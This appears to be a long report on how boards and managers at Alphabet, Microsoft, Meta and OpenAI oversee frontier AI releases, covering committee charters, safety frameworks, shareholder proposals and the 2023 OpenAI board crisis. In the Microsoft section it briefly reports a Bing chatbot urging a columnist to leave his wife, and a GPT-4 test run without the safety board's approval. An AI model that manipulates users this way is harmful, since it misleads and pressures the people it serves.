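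Money is probably a large part of the explanation. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and depended on its parent, which waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. An owner paying that much has good reason to want control of the results. The founders could have refused to sell in 2014, but afterwards they had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving. Google's shareholders might also reasonably have objected if the company had given away control of research they had paid for.

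DeepMind has become more closely tied to Google since then. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and made the combined division responsible for Gemini. In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) describes the August 2026 leadership change as a shift of power from London to California, and notes two competing explanations of why Hassabis stepped back. His new title of chair does not make him independent, since he chairs a division of the company and is also an Alphabet executive.

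On the day of that change, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that will try to automate research. According to Nolan, Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet, a founding investor, was evidently willing to fund a company with the kind of freedom it had refused DeepMind, but Discovery Loop does not make Gemini, and Alphabet can do without control of it.

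### The advisory council of 2019

While the talks with DeepMind continued, Google tried to bring in outsiders. On March 26, 2019, it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. The council was to meet four times that year, discuss difficult questions about Google's use of AI and publish a summary of its discussions.

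The council could only give advice. It had no right to see a particular product before its release and no vote on any decision. Kelsey Piper argued in *Vox* at the time that members could not understand everything Google was doing with AI in four meetings, let alone guide it.

The council never met. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her past statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google told *Vox* that the council could not work as intended in the current environment and dissolved it.

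The immediate cause of the council's dissolution was a dispute over who was on it, and its lack of power had little to do with it. But that lack of power made the council easy to give up, because Google needed nobody's permission to dissolve it and lost no formal check on its decisions. Kent Walker, who had announced the council, now co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council, whose members all work for the company.

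### Expertise and independence

Insiders understand the tests and can act quickly, which is a good reason to leave these decisions to them. Between late July and early November 2026, Google DeepMind published or updated ten model cards in the Gemini family. Alphabet's full board meets much less often than that. If directors had to vote on every model, either releases would wait for months or the directors would approve most of them without much thought.

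Internal reviewers have also turned down products. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2021 that Google's cloud division had refused, after weeks of internal discussion, to help a financial company use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google had also blocked new features for detecting emotions. The company lost some business through these decisions, which no outsider forced on it.

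Delaying a flagship model would do far more damage. When Kavukcuoglu took charge in August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June release, several leading researchers had left for competitors, and Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news of the reorganization, according to Nolan. Kavukcuoglu announced Argon eight weeks later. Anyone at Google who thought the model needed more time would have had to persuade executives who badly needed a success and probably had some influence over that person's career.

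This doesn't mean that Google released Argon too early. Its long report on the model included some unflattering results, which the company might have withheld if the reviews were only a formality. But reviewers' independence matters most when their findings conflict with what executives want, and outsiders can't see how often that happens at Google or whose view prevails.

Directors could take part without reviewing every model. The framework already requires a written safety case for each model that reaches a critical level. Alphabet's board could make a committee the "appropriate governance function" for those models alone and leave the rest to managers. If the Risk and Compliance Committee did this, its members would need to be available at short notice, and the board would have to give them the power to refuse approval.

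## Committee oversight of AI at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta have both put AI in the charter of a board committee, which Alphabet's board declined to do in 2024. This makes it easier to tell which directors are responsible for AI, but managers at both companies still decide which models to release. Meta's committee also has some unusual powers over privacy, which a regulator insisted on after the company broke its promises to users.

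### Microsoft's committee

Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) divides oversight of AI between the full board and its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The board oversees "AI strategy risk". The committee helps the board oversee the governance and regulation of AI, and gives "oversight and guidance" on responsible AI policies. A proposal to delay an unsafe flagship model would concern both, because safety is part of responsible AI and a delay would set back the company's strategy. The committee would probably take the proposal to the full board, since nothing in Microsoft's description indicates that it could decide the matter itself.

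Managers give the committee "regular updates" on whether Microsoft can build and use AI responsibly and in line with regulation. Microsoft doesn't specify how often, but the committee met four times in the year ending June 2025. The company is more precise about cybersecurity, which the full board reviews at least once a quarter, including the results of simulated break-ins. Microsoft could easily promise the same quarterly board review for the safety tests of its frontier models.

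AI is only one of ten subjects on the committee's list, along with climate change, antitrust, privacy, national security, trade, human rights and others. The committee also reviews lobbying and political spending, and four meetings a year can't leave much time for any of these subjects. As at Alphabet, the directors probably hear about AI mostly from the executives in charge of it. The leaders of Microsoft's corporate responsibility work report to Brad Smith, the company's president, who reports to the chief executive, Satya Nadella.

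Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, chaired the five-member committee in October 2025. The member who knew the most about AI was Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Hoffman is leaving Microsoft's board in December 2026. Emma Walmsley, another member, is not standing for re-election at the annual meeting on December 8, according to *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The committee will lose much of its experience as Microsoft builds more powerful models of its own.

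Nadella chairs Microsoft's board, but the lead independent director has the final say over its agenda and can hire outside advisers who report directly to the board. If she wanted the directors to discuss a particular model, Nadella could not keep it off the agenda.

### Who approves a model at Microsoft

For years Microsoft depended on OpenAI for its most capable models. In 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, and it has since put more effort into its own models. Suleyman was one of the DeepMind founders who had wanted independent trustees.

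Microsoft published its safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in February 2025. It covers cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and advanced autonomy, which includes the ability to automate AI research. Microsoft first runs relatively simple tests as an early warning. If a model does well enough on them, testers examine it more closely and rate each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may deploy a model with a high or critical rating only after safeguards bring the risk down to medium or low.

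The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or people they choose, make the final decision. They receive the test results from before and after the safeguards, along with a written recommendation that must include arguments that the safeguards are adequate and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Naming executive officers is clearer than Google's reference to an "appropriate governance function", although an executive could delegate the decision quite far down the company.

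The framework mentions the board only in general terms, as one of the company's ordinary forms of oversight alongside internal audit. Directors can therefore check whether managers followed the rules, but they have no vote on a model. The checking may also fall to a different committee from the one responsible for AI, because Microsoft's Audit Committee reviews the internal auditors' work every quarter. If the auditors found that managers had skipped a test, the Audit Committee might learn of it before the committee responsible for AI.

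Microsoft also promises to pause developing and deploying a model if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. The promise is valuable, but it leaves executives to decide whether their own safeguards have failed.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI jointly created the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models for major risks and approve them before either company deployed them. Despite its name, it was not a board of directors.

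In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without first getting the safety board's approval. This became public in June 2024, when Kevin Roose wrote in the *New York Times* about Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who said he had been told about the unapproved test. By Kokotajlo's account, the board found out only after reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

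Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied this and told the newspaper that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft investigated further, and Shaw acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. He said the board approved them later.

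Microsoft's admission confirms the main point, which Kokotajlo had heard only secondhand. His claim that the board then did nothing is harder to judge, because approval after the fact might have followed a serious review or been a formality once the model was already in use.

Microsoft went ahead with the test without asking the Deployment Safety Board, and nobody seems to have overruled the board. Search engines constantly try out changes on a small share of their users, so the people running the test may not have thought of it as a release. A board with the power to stop releases therefore needs a clear definition of what counts as one, and someone outside the product team has to notice when one is about to happen.

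OpenAI's directors were no better informed. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that the independent directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. These accounts do not mention Microsoft's directors.

Microsoft released a Bing chatbot based on GPT-4 to the public in February 2023. Within days, in a long conversation, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges. A committee that meets every three months could hardly have responded so fast, but a user had complained about the chatbot's rude behavior on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022, so directors had plenty of time to ask questions before the public release.

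### Meta's new committees

Until June 2025, two committees of Meta's board shared most of its AI-related work. The first oversaw the accounts and "certain risk exposures", according to Meta's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2024). The second oversaw privacy and product compliance, and its duties included "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation", according to Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024).

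The board then replaced both with two new committees, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The Audit & Privacy Committee took over the accounts, privacy and product compliance. The Risk & Strategy Committee reviews the company's plans and advises the board on how much risk to accept in pursuing them.

Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) still covers AI, but its wording is narrower. It lists "generative AI" as one area of product compliance, next to cybersecurity and the well-being of young users, and no longer includes the word "development". A model that is still in training or used only by Meta's own staff is not obviously a product, so a director could reasonably think it falls outside the committee's mandate. The full board covers at least part of this gap. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, told shareholders in 2026 that the board oversees Meta's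 AI strategy, including the development of frontier models.

Meta merged two board committees in June 2025, combining oversight of legal risks and the accounts. Alphabet did almost the opposite in October 2025, when it separated the two. Since May 2026 Meta's Audit & Privacy Committee has had three members, Nancy Killefer, Peggy Alford and John Arnold, who oversee the accounts, taxes, cybersecurity, generative AI, youth safety, European digital law and the privacy program. The committee met five times between June and December 2025. The two earlier committees had met a total of nine times from January to May, although some of the difference reflects the merger.

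The members' independence is open to question too. Until May 2026 one of them was Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, a chip company that received about $2.3 billion from Meta in 2025. The board decided that this did not interfere with his judgment, and he met the formal requirements for independence. He presumably stayed out of decisions about Broadcom, but his company benefited from Meta's demand for AI hardware. Another director, Dina Powell McCormick, left the board to join Meta's management, where she helps lead its computing infrastructure group.

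Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) does not mention AI, safety or any particular risk. The committee reviews strategic plans, including those for technology and products, and recommends how the board should balance growth against "the Company's risk exposures". As at Alphabet, this wording covers only risks to the company. Meta created the committee in June 2025, and it met twice that year.

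One of the committee's four members is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cause deaths. A committee that weighs risk against growth should probably hear that argument. But the other three members are two investors and the head of a mixed martial arts company, so it is hard to see who would argue the opposite with as much knowledge of the technology.

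### A privacy committee by order of a regulator

The most demanding parts of the Audit & Privacy Committee's charter come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers and competition. In 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The FTC concluded that Facebook, as Meta was then called, had violated an earlier privacy order. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order, which took effect in 2020.

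The order required an independent privacy committee on the board. Meta has since merged that committee with others, but the current charter preserves its special rules:

- Members must be independent of the company and able to understand privacy and compliance programs. The board cannot appoint or remove a member unless its nominating committee, which also consists of independent directors, recommends it.
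- Every quarter, managers must brief the committee on serious privacy risks, including any they have reported before and still not fixed.
- An outside assessor examines the privacy program every two years. The assessor also meets the committee each quarter, partly with no managers in the room.
- Managers propose the assessor and the employees who run the privacy program, but the committee can reject their choices. Only a majority of the committee can remove any of these people from their positions.

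Mark Zuckerberg therefore can't dismiss the assessor for reporting problems, even though he controls most of the votes at Meta. The order also requires him to certify each quarter that the privacy program complies, and he could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

This goes well beyond the lawsuit settlement at Alphabet, which only requires the new committee to receive reports from the company's own managers. Meta's charter, like Alphabet's governance guidelines, includes a disclaimer that it does not by itself create legally binding obligations. The disclaimer makes little difference for privacy, because the FTC's order binds the company anyway, but it matters a great deal for generative AI, which the board can delete from the charter at any time.

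The committee still can't forbid a product. The order requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, but the company's employees do the reviews and decide how to respond to the results.

### Whether the privacy committee worked

Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, argued in 2019 that it did nothing about Facebook's business model. The company made its money by collecting data for advertising, so he thought it would still have a strong incentive to break the rules. A committee of directors does little to address that objection, because the directors also want the company to make money.

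The order changed how Meta spent its money. In January 2025 the company said it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. That shows effort, but a company of Meta's size can spend a lot on compliance without changing its practices much.

The strongest evidence against the arrangement is the FTC's May 2023 accusation that Meta had failed to comply fully with the order. The agency reported that the outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program, which the agency considered serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. Meta called the accusation a political stunt and fought the agency in court.

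Not all of this counts against the committee. Some of the conduct the FTC complained about, such as misleading parents about a messaging app for children, happened before the order took effect. The independent assessor also found and recorded problems, which suggests that the arrangement worked as a way of gathering information. Meta's directors had a right to hear about the same problems every quarter. Either they did not press managers hard enough to fix them, or managers needed longer than the FTC was willing to wait.

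The FTC evidently thought better information was not enough. It proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied with the order. This would have let an outsider block any Meta release, including AI products. A flaw in one part of the program could have held up an unrelated product, but Meta would have had a very strong reason to fix the flaw.

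Later evidence is mixed at best. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. That October it cut jobs in the department that did these reviews. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, sued the company, alleging that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that his managers had ignored his warnings that this might violate the FTC's order. Meta disputed his account and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

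The order seems to have made it much harder for Meta's directors to remain unaware of privacy problems, but there is less evidence that it made them act on those problems.

### Who decides about Meta's models

Meta published the first version of its safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes described in the framework, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would help significantly but not be enough on its own, Meta would keep it inside the company until safeguards had lowered the risk. Researchers inside and outside Meta contributed to the assessment, and a group of senior managers made the decision. The framework gave directors no role in that decision.

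Those managers changed soon afterwards. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI teams into a new division under Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and within months had divided it into four groups and cut about 600 jobs. The board also created its new committees in June 2025. The two changes may have been unrelated, but new directors were taking over AI oversight just as the managers they had to question were changing.

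An episode from that summer suggests that a charter's wording guarantees little. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which had allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. The company confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. It isn't clear whether any director had seen the rules, and directors can't read every internal document. But the rules involved both AI and the well-being of young people, and the charters in force before and after June 2025 each assigned those subjects to a committee of directors.

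### Beside Alphabet

| | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is AI in a committee's charter? | No | Yes, as "responsible artificial intelligence" | Yes, as "generative AI", under product compliance |
| Who oversees it? | The full board, with help from the Risk and Compliance Committee and the Audit Committee | The full board for strategy; the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee for governance, regulation and responsible AI | The full board for strategy and frontier models; the Audit & Privacy Committee for product compliance |
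| Do release decisions reach directors? | No sign that they do | Executive officers or their delegates decide | Senior managers decided under the 2025 framework |
| Does an outside order shape the committee? | Yes, a lawsuit settlement about antitrust, for at least four years | None appears in the 2025 proxy statement | Yes, an FTC order about privacy, for 20 years |

Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee charter, unlike the others, does not mention AI, but this is the least important of these differences. Adding AI to the charter would let shareholders know whom to blame if something went wrong and give the committee's directors a better reason to ask for test results, but it would not give them a vote.

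A regulator could adapt most of the FTC's rules to frontier models. An outside tester could report to a committee every quarter with no executives present, and managers would have to list the dangers they had found in earlier models and not yet fixed. The company would need the committee's consent to remove its head of safety testing. These rules would help directors who now depend on summaries from the people whose work they are judging.

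Managers would still make the release decision unless the regulator also required an assessor's approval, as the FTC wanted to do in 2023. That would be harder with AI than with privacy, because Meta's assessor could compare the company's conduct with a long and detailed order, while developers of frontier models still largely write their own thresholds and decide what risk is acceptable.

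## Who elects and removes the directors

Shareholders elect the boards of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the three companies that rely on ordinary committees. Anyone who controls a majority of the votes can therefore replace directors, including risk committee members who challenge managers. Alphabet's two founders together control a majority, Mark Zuckerberg alone controls one at Meta, and no one does at Microsoft.

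Shareholders have also proposed three times since 2023 that Alphabet's board take clearer responsibility for AI risk, and all three proposals failed. The founders could have defeated them alone, but most other shareholders who voted also opposed the proposals.

### Who controls the votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, gives these figures for April 2026:

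| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, traded on the stock market | 5.82 billion | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B, held almost entirely by insiders | 0.84 billion | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C, traded on the stock market and used to pay employees | 5.46 billion | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes at Alphabet and Sergey Brin has 25.3%. Because many other shareholders don't vote, the founders' shares made up about 60% of the votes counted on most items at the June 2026 meeting.

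Every director at Alphabet stands for election each year and needs a majority of the votes. Shareholders may not concentrate their votes on a single candidate, a practice that lets a minority win a seat at some companies. They can remove directors without giving a reason.

Suppose Alphabet's seven independent directors outvoted Page, Brin and Sundar Pichai to delay a frontier model. The delay would be valid, but the founders could replace those directors at the next annual meeting, or possibly sooner. The independent directors would be safer if the founders disagreed, because Page's and Brin's votes would nearly cancel out and the other shareholders would decide.

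Pichai has almost no votes. The board could dismiss him much more easily than it could defy the founders, and he probably has to worry more about the founders' opinion than the other directors'.

The founders' votes sometimes protect independent directors too. John Hennessy, the board's chair, won 85% of the vote in 2026, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that he would have won only 54% without the Class B shares. He also chairs the committee that reviews the risks of the share structure, which may be why so many outside shareholders opposed him.

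Zuckerberg is in a stronger position at Meta than either founder is at Alphabet. He controls 60.8% of the votes, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), and he is also the chief executive. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then elect a new board that would reinstate him. (Anthropic's founders have a narrow majority of its general vote, but that vote elects only a minority of the directors.)

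At Microsoft each share has one vote, and Satya Nadella owns far too few shares to protect his job. Directors who overruled him would answer to many funds and individuals, none of whom could remove them alone. But even a small shareholder can put pressure on such a board. In 2013 ValueAct, a fund with less than 1% of Microsoft's shares, got the company to promise it a board seat.

### Three proposals on AI risk

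Despite its title, the 2023 proposal *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* asked only for an independent review of how well the Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw risks to "public well-being", even where the company was obeying the law. The proponents cited privacy settlements, antitrust cases and misinformation on YouTube. They also complained that Google had forced out researchers who raised ethical concerns about AI.

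The remedies that the review might recommend included a separate risk committee and a way for employees to report problems anonymously to the board.

The board opposed the proposal. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records 1.07 billion votes for it and 11.72 billion against. Support was 8.3% under Alphabet's rules, which count abstentions. ICCR (2023), a coalition of religious and other investors, puts it at 8.40%. Alphabet has since created the committee, but not an anonymous channel to the board for concerns about AI safety.

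The investment firm Trillium's *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) made a narrower request. It asked the board to state in the committee's charter that the committee was responsible for overseeing AI and for making sure that managers fully carried out Google's AI principles. Trillium argued that shareholders could not tell how the board resolved conflicts between those principles and the company's financial goals. It also pointed out that many shareholders own shares in a wide range of companies, so harm that Google's AI does to other companies may cost them money too.

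The board replied that the committee's existing duties already covered AI. In his letter to shareholders that year, Hennessy wrote that regular reports from the committee and from managers kept the board "deeply involved". Some of Trillium's supporters largely agreed. The fund manager EdenTree supported the proposal because it would put in writing what the committee was already doing, according to PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) reports 935 million votes for the proposal and 11.69 billion against, which is 7.4% in favor.

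The third attempt, Proposal 12 at the June 2026 meeting, asked for the Audit Committee to formally oversee AI. It came after the charters had stopped mentioning civil and human rights. The Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE) filed it jointly with Parnassus Investments, an American fund manager, and PFA, a Danish pension company (SHARE, 2026).

The board answered that it and three committees already covered AI, and that its members knew enough about technology not to need "prescriptive charter updates".

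SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) gave a fairly strong response to this, arguing that when responsibility is spread over a whole board and three committees, nobody is clearly accountable, and shareholders can't be sure there is a defined process for bringing serious AI problems to the directors. SHARE also noted that Alphabet had explained who oversaw AI under the new arrangement only because a shareholder proposal forced it to reply.

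In 2025 Google dropped a promise in its AI principles not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. SHARE said in its notice that shareholders were left wondering whether the board had even known about the change.

The proposal got 461 million votes, or 3.73%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* nevertheless credits it with leading the company to create the Risk and Compliance Committee. That can't be right, because the committee came from the antitrust settlement, and Proposal 12 is a complaint about the charters that resulted.

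The low vote may make it harder for the proponents to bring a similar proposal again. Federal rules at the time let a company leave a proposal off the ballot if a similar one had recently won less than 5% of the vote.

### What the founders' votes changed

At the same meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote received 31.10% support. Both proposals failed, but a rough calculation shows that they failed for different reasons.

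Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so support among Class A holders can only be estimated. The simplest assumptions are that every shareholder voted and that every Class B vote went against both proposals. All the support then came from Class A shares, which have 41.1% of the votes. On that basis, about 9% of Class A votes supported Proposal 12 (3.73 ÷ 41.1) and about 76% supported equal voting (31.10 ÷ 41.1).

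Many Class A holders didn't vote. About 1.23 billion votes were not represented at the meeting. Brokers held another 580 million for clients who had given no instructions, and these don't count on shareholder proposals. If all the Class B holders voted, Class A holders cast about 4.0 billion of the 12.4 billion votes that counted, or 32.4%. Dividing by 32.4 instead of 41.1 raises both estimates, because the same support came from a smaller group of voters.

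| 2026 proposal | Official result | Outside support, assuming full turnout | Outside support at actual turnout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per share | 31.10% | 76% | 96% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | 12.21% | 30% | 38% |
| Outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.26% | 23% | 29% |
| Proposal 12, on AI oversight | 3.73% | 9% | 11.5% |

The figures in the last column are upper limits. If some Class B holders supported a proposal or didn't vote, support among Class A holders was lower.

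Even so, the proposal for equal voting clearly had a majority among outside shareholders, with 3.85 billion votes in favor. Class B holders other than Alphabet's directors and executives had about 650 million votes. Even if all of those were cast in favor, the remaining 3.2 billion would be more than half of all Class A votes, including those not cast.

The founders' votes therefore explain why equal voting failed. They don't explain the failure of Proposal 12, which would have lost badly without them.

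The two earlier proposals on AI risk got more support from outside shareholders, but still far less than a majority. In 2024 a proposal for equal voting got 3.96 billion votes. If none of these came from Class B shares, outside shareholders cast at least that many votes, so the 935 million for Trillium's proposal were at most 24% of the outside vote. The same method gives at most 27% for the 2023 proposal.

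At Meta, a 2026 proposal to give all shares equal voting rights received 26.5% of the vote. If all shares were voted and Zuckerberg opposed the proposal, about 68% of the other votes were in favor.

### Why most other shareholders voted no

Many large investors take the advice of proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote on ballot items. Glass Lewis, one of the two biggest, thinks that investors were reluctant to overrule Alphabet's board because the proponents had not identified a clear problem. It also suggests that some investors worried about overloading audit committees.

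The second objection seems right, because the Audit Committee was already busy with the accounts. The Risk and Compliance Committee would have been a more natural choice, though it had the same members.

The first objection is harder to assess. Outsiders can't easily show that a board is failing to oversee AI when the board publishes so little about its oversight. But SHARE mostly cited privacy, antitrust and copyright cases, and it did not name a frontier model that Google had released despite contrary evidence from its own safety tests.

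Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, also voted against Proposal 12. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, explained that it does not support such proposals when it sees no "significant gaps" in how a company manages or reports the risk. It gave the same explanation for opposing four other proposals at the meeting, so we can infer little from it about how closely the manager had examined Alphabet's charters.

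The fund voted to re-elect all ten of Alphabet's directors, including both founders, but it did not defer to the company on every vote. It voted against the executives' pay and for equal voting rights, an assessment of AI misinformation and a report on the privacy of customer data. Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) describes the privacy proposal as part of a campaign about governments' use of Google's cloud and AI.

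The biggest American fund managers must have been mostly unconvinced too. According to the last full counts in Alphabet's 2026 statement to shareholders, BlackRock and Vanguard together held about 850 million Class A shares, nearly twice the total vote for Proposal 12, so they can't both have voted all their shares for it.

The low support is a little surprising. In a 2026 Glass Lewis survey cited by SHARE, almost half of American investors said that a charter or similar document should set out the board's oversight of AI. Perhaps many of them liked the idea but thought the Audit Committee was the wrong place for it. The survey may also have counted each respondent equally, while a few enormous funds hold a large share of Alphabet's votes.

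Investors have also become less willing to support this kind of proposal across companies. Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025) reports that ISS, the other large proxy adviser, backed 12% of environmental and social proposals in 2025, down from more than half in 2024. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) describes efforts by American officials to reduce the influence of proxy advisers and large funds over companies.

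This probably explains most of the drop in support since Trillium's proposal. Between 2024 and 2026, the vote for AI oversight at Alphabet fell by half, from 7.4% to 3.7%, and the vote for a proposal about AI misinformation fell by nearly half, from 17.6% to 9.3%. The drop need not mean that shareholders had become happier with the board's oversight in particular.

The general decline doesn't explain why the misinformation proposal got more than twice as much support in both years. Investors seem more willing to ask a company for information than to tell its directors how to divide their work.

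### Whether founder control makes a company more careful

Alphabet's board argues that the share structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and lets managers make large, long-term investments, such as those in AI. This could be good for safety, because investors who disliked the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 could sell their shares but couldn't elect directors who would hurry the next model.

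If Page and Brin wanted to delay an Alphabet model for six more months of testing, no other shareholder could outvote them. Microsoft's board would have to persuade investors that such a delay was worthwhile, and might well face another activist fund like ValueAct.

Founder control also protects a founder who wants to move faster. The board's defense of the structure mentions the freedom to take "calculated risks" but not the freedom to delay a product. Founder control does not reduce pressure from competitors either. Zuckerberg has had less to fear from shareholders than almost any other chief executive, yet he spent billions in 2025 rebuilding Meta's AI division.

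The proponents of equal voting at Alphabet, led by the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, objected that Page and Brin have kept control even though they no longer run the company. They suggested phasing out the extra votes within about seven years. They also pointed out that Google pays its employees partly in Class C shares, which carry no votes, so employees can't use those shares to help elect directors. That seems a loss for safety, because some of those employees know a lot about the models.

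With one vote per share, the founders' Class A and B holdings would give them only about 6% of the vote. This probably would not have made Alphabet's board more cautious about AI so far, because few outside shareholders supported Proposal 12. It would matter more if a Google model did serious harm because the directors had ignored a warning. The other shareholders would then probably want to replace the directors, and at present they could do so only if at least one of the founders agreed.

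## OpenAI in 2023: a board that removed its chief executive and was reversed

In 2023, OpenAI's directors sat on the board of a nonprofit, which has no owners, and they chose their own successors, so nobody outside the board could vote them out. This gave them an independence that Alphabet's directors lack. They used that independence in November to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within a week he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

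Much of the early reporting described this as a fight between AI safety and commerce. Better evidence came out in 2025 and 2026, when most of the people involved testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. In that lawsuit Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and others of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich themselves.

### Control on paper

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It needed far more money for computing than donors were giving, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit company that could take investment. The nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed this company, so the nonprofit's directors had the final say over the business. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit.

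The operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company put the duty to the mission before "any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a group that criticized OpenAI's later restructuring. The agreement also advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025). Under rules that OpenAI published in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft was the largest investor but had no seat on the board.

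Full control presumably included the right to delay a model, but the directors used their power over the chief executive's job instead.

The board had six directors that autumn. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the company's chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Several other directors, including Reid Hoffman, had left that year.

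Those departures were important to Altman's removal. In October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Four of the six directors voted for removal, the smallest possible majority.

### November 16 to 21

Sutskever first discussed his concerns with the independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for screenshots to support them. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

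On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

The board told Altman of his removal in a video call on Friday. It announced the decision the same day, giving as its only reason that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as president. He quit within hours, and SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers were leaving too.

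Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning. On Friday he assured customers that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" from OpenAI and remained committed "to Mira and the team" (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

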